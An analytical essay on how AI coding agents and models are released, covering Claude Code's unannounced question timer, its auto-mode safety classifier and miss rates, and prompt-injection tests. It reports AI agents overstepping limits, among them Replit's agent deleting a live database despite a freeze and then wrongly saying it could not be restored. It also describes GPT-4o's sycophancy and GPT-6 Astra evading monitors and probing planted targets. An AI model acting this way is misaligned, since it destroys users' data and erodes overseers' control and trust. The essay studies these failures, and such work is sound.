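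Alders had Claude do most of the article's research and advised readers to check it. The main facts hold up. Anthropic's official release notes, *v2.1.198*, list more than 30 changes but not the timer. Tech Dev Notes' *Claude Code 2.1.198* (2026), an independent comparison with the previous version, found new settings for an away-from-keyboard countdown. It lists the release at 06:17 UTC, more than 14 hours before Anthropic published its notes, so the first people to update had no notes to read.

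Aleksey Nogin, a user, filed an issue on GitHub at 02:54 UTC on 2 July, according to the timeline that Claude compiled for Alders. Within an hour, another user had posted an undocumented setting that controlled the timer. Anthropic released version 2.1.199 the same day and listed 24 changes, but again did not mention the timer. On 3 July, 38 hours after the complaint, Anthropic released a fix in version 2.1.200 and announced in the notes that questions would no longer continue by default. The issue eventually received 384 thumbs-up and 143 comments.

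Anthropic had needed 15 days to fix the bug that erased Claude's reasoning. The timer was much easier to diagnose because the program displayed a message whenever time ran out. But a quick fix didn't help users whose agents had already made a bad choice, or those who had turned off automatic updates because of the timer.

Thariq Shihipar, who built the question tool, took responsibility on the forum Hacker News. Shihipar had received many complaints that questions were blocking long jobs. The timer was meant to fix this, and staff liked it. Shihipar wrote that the change should still have been opt-in and listed in the changelog, and that the tool was never meant to be a safety gate, although some users had come to treat it as one.

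Shihipar was trying to solve a real problem. Alders had also left Claude Code to work for hours and come back to find that it had stopped early with a question. But 60 seconds is too short even for someone at their desk. One user in the same discussion turned to a second screen to look up the answer in documentation, and the agent had moved on by the time they turned back.

A defender of the change pointed out in the Hacker News discussion that the timer applied to questions and not to permission prompts, which ask whether the agent may run a particular command. This is a good defence for users who still read those prompts, but many had switched them off. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks entirely. In those sessions, the agent may have stopped for a person only when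 it asked a question.

Anthropic was careful about approval elsewhere in the same release. According to its release notes, a message from one agent to another never counts as the user's approval. But the timer gave the user's silence much the same practical effect as approval.

The feature still exists as an option. Tsukuboshi (2026), in *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)*, lists choices of 60 seconds, five minutes, ten minutes and never, which is the default. The setting works only in a user's personal configuration, so nobody can turn it on for colleagues by adding it to a shared project. When the time runs out, the agent takes whichever answer was already selected in the dialog. This is more predictable than letting the agent use its judgment, but the selected answer could still be destructive.

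Cursor's agent had a similar timer. In *While planning, agent questions timing out resulted in agent writing code*, a thread on Cursor's forum, a user of a version built in February 2026 reports that the agent's questions timed out in Plan mode, which is supposed to produce only a plan. The agent then wrote the code and tried to push changes to a database. The reply called this a known issue and perhaps a regression, and advised answering before the time ran out. Cursor treated continuing without an answer as a bug, but Anthropic made it a default about five months later.

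*Codex Auto-Answers Questions?* (Mercer, 2026) explains that the model in Codex can attach a time limit to an individual question. On 31 July, users were still asking OpenAI for a simple way to turn this off. Mercer is a pen name for a company that sells tools for agents, so the article is a weak source for how often the problem occurs, but it includes a test that readers can run. Setting a limit for each question is a better design in principle, since the model could leave it off a dangerous one, but it also lets the model decide when it needs a person to answer.

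### How auto mode reached users

Auto mode removes far more human approvals than the timer did, and Anthropic took months to introduce it. In this mode, Claude Code passes each action to a classifier, a second model that allows or blocks it, instead of asking the user.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the process. Reading files and editing those inside the project need no check. Most other actions, including shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier, which first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it blocks an action, it checks again with more reasoning. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. After a final block, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session,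 a person decides instead.

This design is closer than a timer to the calculation above, because the classifier considers what an action would do and whether the user asked for it. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise deleting branches on a shared server. Anthropic took that example from an internal log of its agents' mistakes, which also includes an attempt to change the structure of a live database.

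In a test on 10,000 real actions by staff, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, it missed 17%, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to.

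Anthropic released auto mode in steps. Staff began trialling it in January. On 24 March it became available to Team plan customers, who had to turn it on, and Enterprise and API customers were due to get it within days. *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic's launch announcement, described it as a research preview and advised people to use it in isolated environments. On 14 August, a week after announcing the change, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise and API customers still had to opt in.

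Before changing the default, Anthropic compared auto mode with the people whose approvals it would replace. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

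Anthropic concluded that auto mode is safer than the way most people use permission prompts. The study supports this for tired or inattentive users, who may well be the majority, since Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts. But the testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose. Someone about to change their company's live database would probably read more carefully. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

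Its data from real sessions are less convincing. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also flag more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, which would change the percentages without any difference in safety.

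Apollo Research, a British company that studies AI safety, also tested auto mode by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic used some of these attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had not seen. Across both sets, the share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. In July, Cat Wu had told Willison that the team had fixed every problem the outside testers found, while acknowledging that auto mode does not catch everything. Her first claim was too strong, since the improved classifier still missed 7% of Apollo's attacks.

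Another company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. It made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the rule of three would put each model's true success rate below about 0.4%. But the attempts were 72 scenarios repeated ten times each, and if repeats of a scenario usually have the same result, the limit is closer to 4%.

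OpenAI took a similar approach with Auto-review, an option it added to Codex in April 2026. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI evaluated the feature before its own staff used it. In their illustration of 10,000 actions, 9,280 stay inside a sandbox, a restricted area where the agent can do limited damage. A second agent reviews the other 720 and rejects seven, and only three of those end with a question to the user. In tests on artificial cases where an agent went too far, the reviewer stopped it 90.3% of the time.

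Auto-review doesn't check what Codex does inside the sandbox, and Claude Code's classifier skips ordinary edits inside the project. OpenAI and Anthropic both rely on users being able to restore earlier versions of their files, but that doesn't work for changes they haven't saved to version control. Anthropic has since started giving the classifier information about unsaved work before a command runs that could discard it.

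### Why one change took months and the other did not

Auto mode took a long time partly because it was hard to build. It needed a classifier, a set of rules and test cases collected from real mistakes, while a timer needs very little code. So not all of the time between January and August can be attributed to caution.

Still, Anthropic could easily have released the timer more carefully. Version 2.1.198 also made subagents, helper agents that take on parts of a task, run in the background by default, which Anthropic's notes describe as "previously a gradual rollout". The company was therefore already staging changes to defaults, but it released the timer, the more sensitive change, without announcing it.

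The most likely explanation is that the team classified the two changes differently. Auto mode was clearly a security feature because it replaced permission prompts. The timer looked like a convenience in a tool that one engineer maintained, and Shihipar wrote, "I did make the decision, and shipped the PR." In April, Anthropic had promised soak periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce the model's intelligence. Ten weeks later, that promise did not clearly apply to the timer, which didn't affect the model's intelligence.

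Anthropic's staff are unusually comfortable with agents that work alone, so their testing gave little protection. Almost all of them used auto mode, according to Wu, so a classifier already stopped many dangerous actions. A customer who had turned off permission checks and relied on the agent to ask had much less protection from the same timer.

A better rule would cover any change that lets the agent do something it previously needed a person for. Such a change would start as an option, appear in the release notes and have a documented off switch before it became a default. This rule would have covered the timer and another change in version 2.1.198, which made background agents upload their finished code and open a draft pull request "instead of stopping to ask". Anthropic announced that change, and a draft is easy to close, but code uploaded to the wrong place may be impossible to recall.

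Even the slower rollout had faults of this kind. In August, Anthropic fixed a one-time offer to make auto mode the default. The offer could appear in sessions that nobody was watching, where a stray keypress could accept it unread. The same version fixed the switch that administrators use to disable auto mode, which had not affected sessions already in that mode.

### Incidents with real damage

*Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by Cyera, which sells data security, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Without the number of sessions the agents ran, a count of known cases can't show how often they cause damage. The individual cases are more useful for learning what went wrong.

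In July 2025, the investor Jason Lemkin was testing Replit, a service that builds and hosts apps from written instructions. He had told its AI agent to make no further changes, but it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored, but Lemkin tried a rollback and it worked. Within days, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the service would automatically separate test databases from live ones, and promised a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

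The model acted against a clear instruction, which was much more dangerous because the product gave it access to the live database during development. A slower release schedule would not have fixed that design. Lemkin's set-up was hardly to blame, since Replit's main attraction is that it handles the set-up.

The user's set-up played a larger part in a similar case a year later. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only some of the data. The developer had given the agent unrestricted access, so this mistake was enough to cause the loss. If the agent's account had been able to change only the test database, the attempt to destroy the live one would have failed with an error.

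Blame is harder to assign for the loss of 48,000 files in September 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* says Claude Code "allegedly" deleted them. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to junctions, which look like ordinary folders but lead to other folders elsewhere on the disk. A command that seems to delete a temporary folder can therefore also delete the files at the other end of a junction. Auto mode might not catch this, because the classifier doesn't receive the output of the agent's commands and may not detect that the folder contains a junction. However, an agent's developer can test for junctions in advance, and Adam Wolff admitted in 2025 that Claude Code's testing on different operating systems was limited.

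The clearest failure of release practice was at Amazon, which shipped an attacker's code in a July 2025 update to Amazon Q, a coding assistant whose VS Code extension had more than 950,000 installations. The attacker had added instructions to the assistant's public code for the agent to wipe the user's computer and delete their cloud resources. According to Amazon's security bulletin, the attacker used an access token with excessive permissions, and Amazon's release process automatically included the new code in version 1.84.0. Amazon published that version on 17 July. Security researchers reported the problem on 23 July, and Amazon released a clean version the next day. The company says a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' systems.

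| Incident | Users exposed | Damage | Time to repair | Safeguard added | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Those who installed version 1.84.0; over 950,000 installations of all versions | None, according to Amazon | 7 days after release, 1 day after the report | Revoked and replaced credentials | Release practice |
| Replit, July 2025 | One known user | Live database deleted, then restored | Replit began changing the product within days | Separate test and live databases | Model and product design |
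| Claude Code timer, July 2026 | Users of two versions | Unwanted choices and wasted work; total not published | 38 hours after the complaint | Timer made optional | Release practice |
| Claude Opus 5 database, July 2026 | One known developer | Database destroyed, partly recovered | Not established | Not established | Model and user's set-up |

A staged rollout would probably not have caught the Amazon Q attack. The malicious code had no effect, so users of the new version would have had the same crash rates and task results as everyone else. If the code had worked, releasing it to even 1% of users first would have wiped thousands of computers. Amazon needed to keep unreviewed code out of its releases. Users who waited a week before updating would have only narrowly avoided the attack, because the researchers reported it on the sixth day.

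## Does releasing faster make software less reliable?

Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI update their coding products very often, and this pace could be one reason for their failures. Engineers were arguing about release speed long before coding agents existed. Some argue that frequent small releases make software more reliable, because a fault is easier to find among a few changes and the fix can be released the next day. Others argue that a shorter cycle leaves less time for testing, and that new changes arrive before anyone knows how well the previous ones worked.

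Release frequency, failure rate (the share of releases that go wrong) and repair time (how long users wait for a fix) are separate measures. Suppose a team makes 100 changes, each with an independent 1% chance of containing a serious fault. If the team releases them all together, the release has a 63% chance of failing. If it releases them one at a time, each release has a 1% chance of failing, but customers get one faulty change on average either way. The main benefit of separate releases is that engineers have one change to examine after a failure instead of 100. @Scale's *Conveyor* (2021), an account of Facebook's release system, gives this as a reason to release often.

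### Firefox's shorter cycle

Until March 2011, Mozilla took about a year to produce each major version of its browser, Firefox. It then began releasing one roughly every six weeks, partly to compete with Google's Chrome. *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?* (Khomh, Dhaliwal and colleagues) compared Firefox 3.6 and 4, from the old schedule, with Firefox 5 to 9, from the new one, using bug reports and the crash reports that Firefox sent to Mozilla.

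The old and new versions did not differ significantly in bugs or crashes reported per day. With so few versions to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference, but a Mozilla contributor's figures also show similar crash rates. Squarefree's *Rapid releases and crashes* gives 1.8 crashes per 100 daily users for Firefox 3.6.20 and 1.6 for 4.0.1, compared with 1.4 for 5.0.1 and 1.6 for 6.0.

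The newer versions did worse on one measure. When they crashed, they did so sooner after the user had started the program. This doesn't necessarily mean that quality fell, because the measure covers only sessions that crashed. If Mozilla had fixed many faults that appear after hours of use but left those that appear in the first minute, the typical crash would have come sooner even though the product had improved.

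The median time to fix a bug seemed to fall from 16 days to six. However, the researchers counted only bugs that engineers had already fixed, and finished within about a year of Firefox 5, so they probably missed the slowest repairs to the new versions. Engineers also fixed a smaller share of bugs during testing than before. In an extended version of the study, Khomh (2015) found that harder bugs were carrying over to later versions.

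Fixes that are finished sooner don't always reach users sooner. *Does the duration of rapid release cycles affect the bug handling activity?* (2021) describes an analysis of 72,114 Firefox issue reports in which engineers fixed problems sooner under the rapid release schedule but took longer to include the fixes in a release. *Is It Safe to Uplift This Patch?* (2017) notes that people had expected the opposite.

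The Firefox studies can't isolate the effect of the schedule, because Mozilla changed other things at the same time. It stopped supporting several versions in parallel, which may have left engineers more time to fix bugs. It also introduced successive test channels with about 100,000, one million and ten million users. Each new version spent six weeks on each channel before it reached more than 100 million people.

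Mozilla released Firefox more often, but, as Squarefree points out, each version still had 12 weeks of stabilisation after its features went in. A coding agent with a new version every weekday would need about 60 versions in testing at once to give each one 12 weeks. Claude Code's stable channel is only about a week behind its latest channel. The Firefox results are encouraging about frequent releases but provide little evidence about short testing.

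Some customers disliked the new schedule anyway. Almost 20% of users stayed on old versions for a very long time, according to Khomh and colleagues. Many of them were companies that did not have time to adapt their systems to each version, and Mozilla began work on an edition with less frequent releases for them.

### Facebook and OANDA

Facebook's engineers released their own code, often within a day or a week, without a separate testing team. *Continuous Deployment at Facebook and OANDA* (Savor, Douglas and colleagues, 2016) examined more than a million code changes and 4,750 recorded failures at Facebook. Between 2008 and 2014, the number of developers grew 20-fold and the code 50-fold, but critical failures barely rose. The paper's trend lines imply that a month with 10,000 more deployments had about four more critical failures, 13 more of medium priority and 61 more of low priority.

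This is good evidence that a company can release many more changes without a matching rise in serious failures. It is weaker evidence about speed, since each developer's output stayed roughly constant and the rise in deployments came mainly from Facebook hiring more developers. The company was also improving its tools throughout, and the failure count includes only problems that employees noticed and recorded.

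The paper does show a trade-off in one period. Between early 2009 and mid-2010, developers' output surged and Facebook needed more urgent repairs. Its efforts to restore quality then reduced that output somewhat.

Rossi (2016) found no direct effect on quality when Facebook's Android app went from a release every eight weeks to one every week over four years. Rossi attributes this to automation, which frequent releases forced the company to expand. The stable quality may owe more to the automation than to the pace, and a company that sped up without automating might have had a worse result. Rossi also found that having staff use the app and customers try test versions was critical to quality.

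The closest thing to a side-by-side test comes from OANDA, a currency-trading company with about 80 developers. It updated its own trading system continuously, while several large banks ran the same software under their own names and refused continuous updates. Each release to the banks contained thousands of changes. Engineers tested these releases much more thoroughly, but when one failed, the cause was harder to find, and by then the developers were working on software several generations newer. Bugs that irritated the banks' customers went unfixed for months.

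I find this comparison fairly persuasive about diagnosis, but it includes no failure counts. OANDA had no database of failures, so Savor and colleagues treated a second deployment within 48 hours as a critical repair. This method counts harmless follow-ups as failures and misses any fault noticed after that window. Some of the researchers had run the fast system themselves. The banks' customised copies may also have been harder to maintain, however often they were updated.

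In OANDA's worst failure, a bug cost the company a significant amount of money within seconds. Its automated tests had detected the bug, but they gave so many false alarms that people ignored them. The failure had little to do with how often OANDA released.

### AI use and unstable releases

Newer evidence comes from DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software professionals every year. Its *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) draws on nearly 5,000 responses from June and July 2025 and combines five measures into two scores.

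| DORA's score | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Throughput | How often a team deploys; how long finished code takes to reach users; how long the team takes to recover from a failed deployment |
| Instability | The share of deployments that need immediate repair; the share that were unplanned and made to fix a problem users had met |

DORA counts repair time as part of throughput, so a team that often breaks things but fixes them within an hour can score high on both throughput and instability. About 38% of respondents said that more than 16% of their releases caused problems, and 57% said they usually restored service within a day.

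In DORA's 2024 survey, each 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with an estimated 1.5% fall in throughput and a 7.2% rise in instability. In 2025, people who had adopted AI more fully reported higher throughput but still reported more instability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget this was no surprise, since there is always pressure to move faster and "stability kind of comes second".

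The 2025 association between AI adoption and instability is modest. DORA shows its size only on a chart whose scale ends at 0.2 standard deviations. If the true figure were 0.2, someone whose AI adoption was one standard deviation above average would rank at about the 58th percentile for instability instead of the 50th.

Releases can become less stable even as the code improves. In the same survey, 59% of respondents thought AI had improved their code and only 10% thought it had made it worse. But if AI makes each change 10% less likely to contain a fault and the team puts 50% more changes into each release, the number of faults per release rises by 35%. DORA suspects that larger batches of code contribute to instability because they are harder to review. AI adoption was more strongly associated with good product performance among teams that kept their batches small.

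Two groups of teams in DORA's survey, with about 40% of respondents, did well on both speed and stability. DORA therefore calls the trade-off between the two a myth, but the result only shows that some teams are good at both. A team with excellent tests can release faster and break less than a team with poor tests, and still break more than it would if it slowed down.

DORA looked for evidence that unstable delivery does less harm where people use more AI, and did not find it. Unstable delivery still went with worse product performance and more burnout. This bears on Lopopolo's argument, made about OpenAI's agent-written program, that corrections take little effort, because if AI lets a team repair things quickly, instability should do less harm.

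All of these results rely on people describing their own work at one point in time. DORA presents them as comparisons between similar people and doesn't claim to show causes. Such descriptions can be badly wrong. DORA cites a study by the research organisation METR in which AI tools slowed developers down by 19%, while the developers believed they had become 20% more efficient. The survey is also a poor guide to companies where agents write most of the code, since 61% of respondents never used AI as an agent.

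The 2026 figures are harder to interpret. The blog post *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (7ynk3r, 2026) attributes several to a DORA report on the return on investment from AI, including a 242% rise in incidents per pull request and a rise of nearly 60% in monthly incidents. If both figures described the same teams, those teams would be making less than half as many pull requests as before, but the post also reports higher output. The numbers probably come from different groups.

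The same post cites a model in which the failure rate rises from 5% to 6% after a team adopts AI. If the team also went from 100 releases a month to 200, it would have 12 failures a month instead of 5.

CircleCI, which sells automated testing tools, analysed more than 28 million automated build-and-test runs for *The new reality of software delivery* (2026). It concludes that teams are writing much more code but getting fewer changes to users, and that recovery from failures is not keeping up. A small group of teams became both faster and more reliable. CircleCI has an interest in finding this problem because its products are meant to solve it, but its conclusion fits DORA's view that AI has sped up writing code more than checking it.

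### Bugs in the coding agents themselves

*Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (Zhang, Uddin and colleagues, 2026) classified 3,864 bugs from closed reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. About two-thirds involved a feature that didn't work properly. About 37% came from configuration or from connections to other software, and only 10% came from the model's behaviour. Most of the reported bugs were therefore ordinary software faults, such as failed logins, and the older research probably applies to them fairly well.

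The 10% figure understates how much the model matters, though. Zhang and colleagues counted wrong answers as a bug only if the tool kept giving them to similar requests, and noted that users rarely report such errors, so a gradual loss of quality would hardly appear in their data. Faulty compaction, for example, accounts for only 38 of the bugs, although OpenAI identified compaction as one cause of the decline in Codex.

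The bug counts also can't show whether near-daily releases make Claude Code less reliable. Claude Code had 2,343 of the bugs, compared with 1,192 for Codex and 329 for Gemini CLI, but a product with more users attracts more reports. The study did not examine how often each company released updates.

### Faults that take weeks to notice

Mozilla's engineers could see from crash reports which version had failed and where in the code. A poor function from a coding agent produces no such report. Even when users notice it, two programmers may disagree about whether it is poor, because one prefers brief code to code that handles every special case and the other doesn't.

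Random variation in the model's results makes a decline even harder to recognise. Suppose a programmer gives an agent ten tasks a day and it normally completes 80% of them. On about a third of days, at least three tasks will fail by chance. If an update lowers the success rate to 70%, three failures become the average, so a programmer who sees three failures in a day can't easily tell whether the agent has become worse.

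The case for small releases depends on finding the faulty change quickly, so it is weaker when a fault only makes failures more frequent. If a change causes a crash every time, engineers can test the middle version of a series, discard the half that can't contain the fault, and repeat. Seven tests are enough to find one bad change among 100. If the fault instead lowers the success rate from 80% to 77%, each test takes nearly 3,000 sessions, and the result may still be wrong.

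When a team is slow to detect a problem, it also has to search a large batch of changes, which frequent releases were supposed to prevent. A team that releases every weekday and notices a decline after a month has more than 20 versions to search, each with perhaps dozens of changes. It may also have introduced other faults in the meantime, as Anthropic did in spring 2026.

For a product like this, the time to detect a fault may matter more than how often the company releases. A rough formula for exposure shows why:

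exposure = faults released × users affected × (time to detect + time to repair)

Suppose a product with a million users gets one hidden fault a month, which takes 20 days to detect and one day to repair. Users' exposure to faults is then 21 million user-days a month. Releasing less often and using the time for tests that caught a quarter of these faults would cut that to about 16 million. Keeping the same pace but detecting faults in ten days would cut it to 11 million.

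When an obvious crash takes an hour to detect and a day to repair, however, halving the detection time reduces exposure by only 2%, so better testing before release is worth much more. Testing is also worth much more than faster detection when the damage is irreversible, such as a deleted database.

DORA's measures would barely reflect a fault like the missing library settings in Codex, which took far longer to detect than to fix. In the survey, teams report how long they take to restore service, and they can't include problems they don't know about, so a company could have excellent scores while its product slowly got worse.

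Frequent releases can slowly make a product worse even when no single change is bad enough to withdraw. Savor and colleagues give an example involving computing power. If each update uses an extra 0.05% of a processor and a company makes 100 updates a week, the increase adds up to 260% in a year. The same could happen to an agent's success rate. Detecting a drop of a tenth of a percentage point would take about 2.5 million sessions per group, so most companies would let such a change through. Thirty such changes would lower the rate by three points.

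To catch this, a company could keep a small random group of users on a version from a month or two earlier and compare them with everyone else. With a few thousand sessions in each group, it would usually detect the three-point loss, even though no test of a single change had found it. Users on the older version would get improvements later, and the company would still need to give them urgent security fixes.

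## Are new models released more cautiously than new features?

Small releases help because engineers can search a few changes for the one that caused a fault. They can't do this with a new model, because training adjusts the model's weights all together and no reviewer can read the difference between two versions. To remove an unwanted behavior, the developer has to train the model further or add a line to the system prompt, which may not work.

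A new model also affects more products than a harness update does. The question timer affected only Claude Code, but a new Claude model that made careless mistakes would make them in Claude Code, in Anthropic's chatbot and in other companies' products that use it. A new model may also have abilities that earlier models lacked, such as breaking into well-defended computers, and rolling it back wouldn't undo any break-ins that had already happened.

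Because of such abilities, models face safety rules that most features don't. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sorts dangerous abilities into levels, regardless of how many people will use the model. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI may not release a model with a "High" ability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A "Critical" ability also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, executives accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

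### The flattering update to GPT-4o

An April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes how the model praised almost any idea uncritically and even supported delusions. ChatGPT is a general chatbot, but the case is useful here because OpenAI explained in detail why it released the update despite its testers' doubts.

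OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. For each update, staff tested many small training changes separately and then combined them. One change in the sycophantic update was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes a model more likely to write answers that score well on a set of reward signals, and people sometimes favour an answer because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

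OpenAI's evals before release generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and OpenAI had no release eval for it. The safety evals that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable results, despite its testers' unease.

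The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI watched usage and feedback for two days, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began returning everyone to the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the faulty version for about three or four days.

A larger trial would not have helped if it had used the same measures, because the fault raised scores on those measures. If 55% of people prefer the flattering version, a trial with a million users will measure this preference more precisely than a trial with 1,000, and the company will be more confident in the wrong decision. Coding agents can have the same problem, since a programmer may give a high rating to an agent that praises a bad design and then builds it.

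A slower rollout might have helped, since users complained about the fault within days. If OpenAI had paused at 5% of users over that weekend, the flattering version would have reached about 25 million weekly users instead of 500 million. Even 25 million users are more than enough to generate complaints.

OpenAI called the release the wrong decision and promised to let problems with personality, reliability or deception block a launch, even when the only evidence was a proxy measure or a tester's judgment. It also promised to add sycophancy evals, give hands-on testing more weight and, in some cases, let volunteers try releases early. It had not announced the update in advance because it expected subtle effects, so it promised to explain even subtle updates in future. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good outage postmortem, but for a personality bug.

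OpenAI also wrote that it had a responsibility to take more care because so many people depended on one system for guidance. But the controls it promised would have been just as useful with a tenth of the users, since its main failure was dismissing evidence it already had.

### Selected access to Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. It gave the model to roughly 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix security flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the launch partners. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) accepted the argument that the software industry needed time to prepare.

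The partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by 2 June, when Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. This suggests that the model's hacking ability was real and that the delay did some good, although the count doesn't show how many flaws the partners repaired.

WaveSpeedAI's *What Is Claude Mythos Preview* quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not plan to make that model generally available, but that it eventually wanted users to deploy "Mythos-class models at scale". Nine weeks later, on 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, describes as the first model of this class for general use.

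Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 at the same time. Constellation Research's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) says it is the same model as Fable 5, but has fewer safeguards and goes only to organisations in Project Glasswing. When a Fable 5 user asks about certain topics in cybersecurity or biology, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers instead. *Behold Mythos!* reports that users see a message when this happens. It also says Anthropic keeps business customers' data from these models for 30 days to help detect malicious activity.

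These safeguards can affect ordinary programming. If someone asks Fable 5 to fix a security hole in a login page, the weaker model may take over partway through, though the message includes the reason for the switch.

Selected access, where the developer chooses organisations by name, differs from a staged rollout, although both start with a small group. Suppose a product has ten million users, and ten of them would use a new model to attack hospitals. A random canary group of 1% has about a 10% chance of including at least one attacker, and all ten eventually get the model if the rollout continues. An opt-in preview is worse, because all ten can volunteer. Selected access keeps most attackers out for as long as the restriction lasts, provided nobody steals an account.

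Giving a model only to selected partners is a poor way to find ordinary faults, though. The partners were expert security teams who mainly used Mythos Preview to search code for security flaws, so their nine weeks of access gave Anthropic little evidence about how the model would handle a vague request from a beginner or a session resumed after a break. This kind of testing can't replace a canary test on a random sample of Claude Code users.

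Price, as well as safety, limited Fable 5's audience. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that Pro, Max and Team subscribers could use it at no extra charge until 22 June. After that they needed credits, until Anthropic could make the model a standard part of their subscriptions again. It also cost twice as much as Opus 4.8. These charges keep usage down, but a shortage of computing power would explain them better than caution would.

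### OpenAI's reviews before staff use and release

OpenAI reached a similar point three months later with GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. The company's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen the safeguards.

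The safeguards had to deal with people misusing the model and with the model taking harmful actions nobody had asked for. To reduce misuse, OpenAI trained Astra to refuse more often. In tests designed to trick it into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and watches for suspicious accounts, but the calculation shows why it still restricted Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to selected testers.

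To test for unrequested harm, OpenAI gave the models very hard security tasks and planted tempting targets in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards in customers' versions, tried to access the targets in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less useful for catching bad behaviour, and that Astra sometimes succeeded in evading the company's monitors when researchers told it to. OpenAI released Astra anyway, noting that these failures came largely from tests that pushed the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than its predecessor.

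OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September to selected organisations first, with paying ChatGPT customers and API developers to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A few days are enough to notice a broken login or a badly calibrated classifier, but not to learn whether the model writes code that causes trouble a month later.

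These safeguards can also disrupt legitimate work by users of coding products. OpenAI warned that its monitor might wrongly pause such work, including long tasks unrelated to security. A Codex user can review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops. If the monitor wrongly stopped one session in 10,000, a product with 10 million sessions a day would interrupt 1,000 of them daily.

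In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out three stages for its most capable models: research, staff use and release to customers. A model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each of the last two stages. The most detailed outside summary, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), describes how the safeguards change.

| Stage | Where people use the model | Main protections |
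|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated computers without live internet access | Isolation and monitoring |
| Staff use | Everyday work, with access to the internet, Slack and OpenAI's source code | Training the model to behave as intended, classifiers, monitoring |
| Release | Customers' own products and computers | The same training and classifiers, plus investigation of suspicious users |

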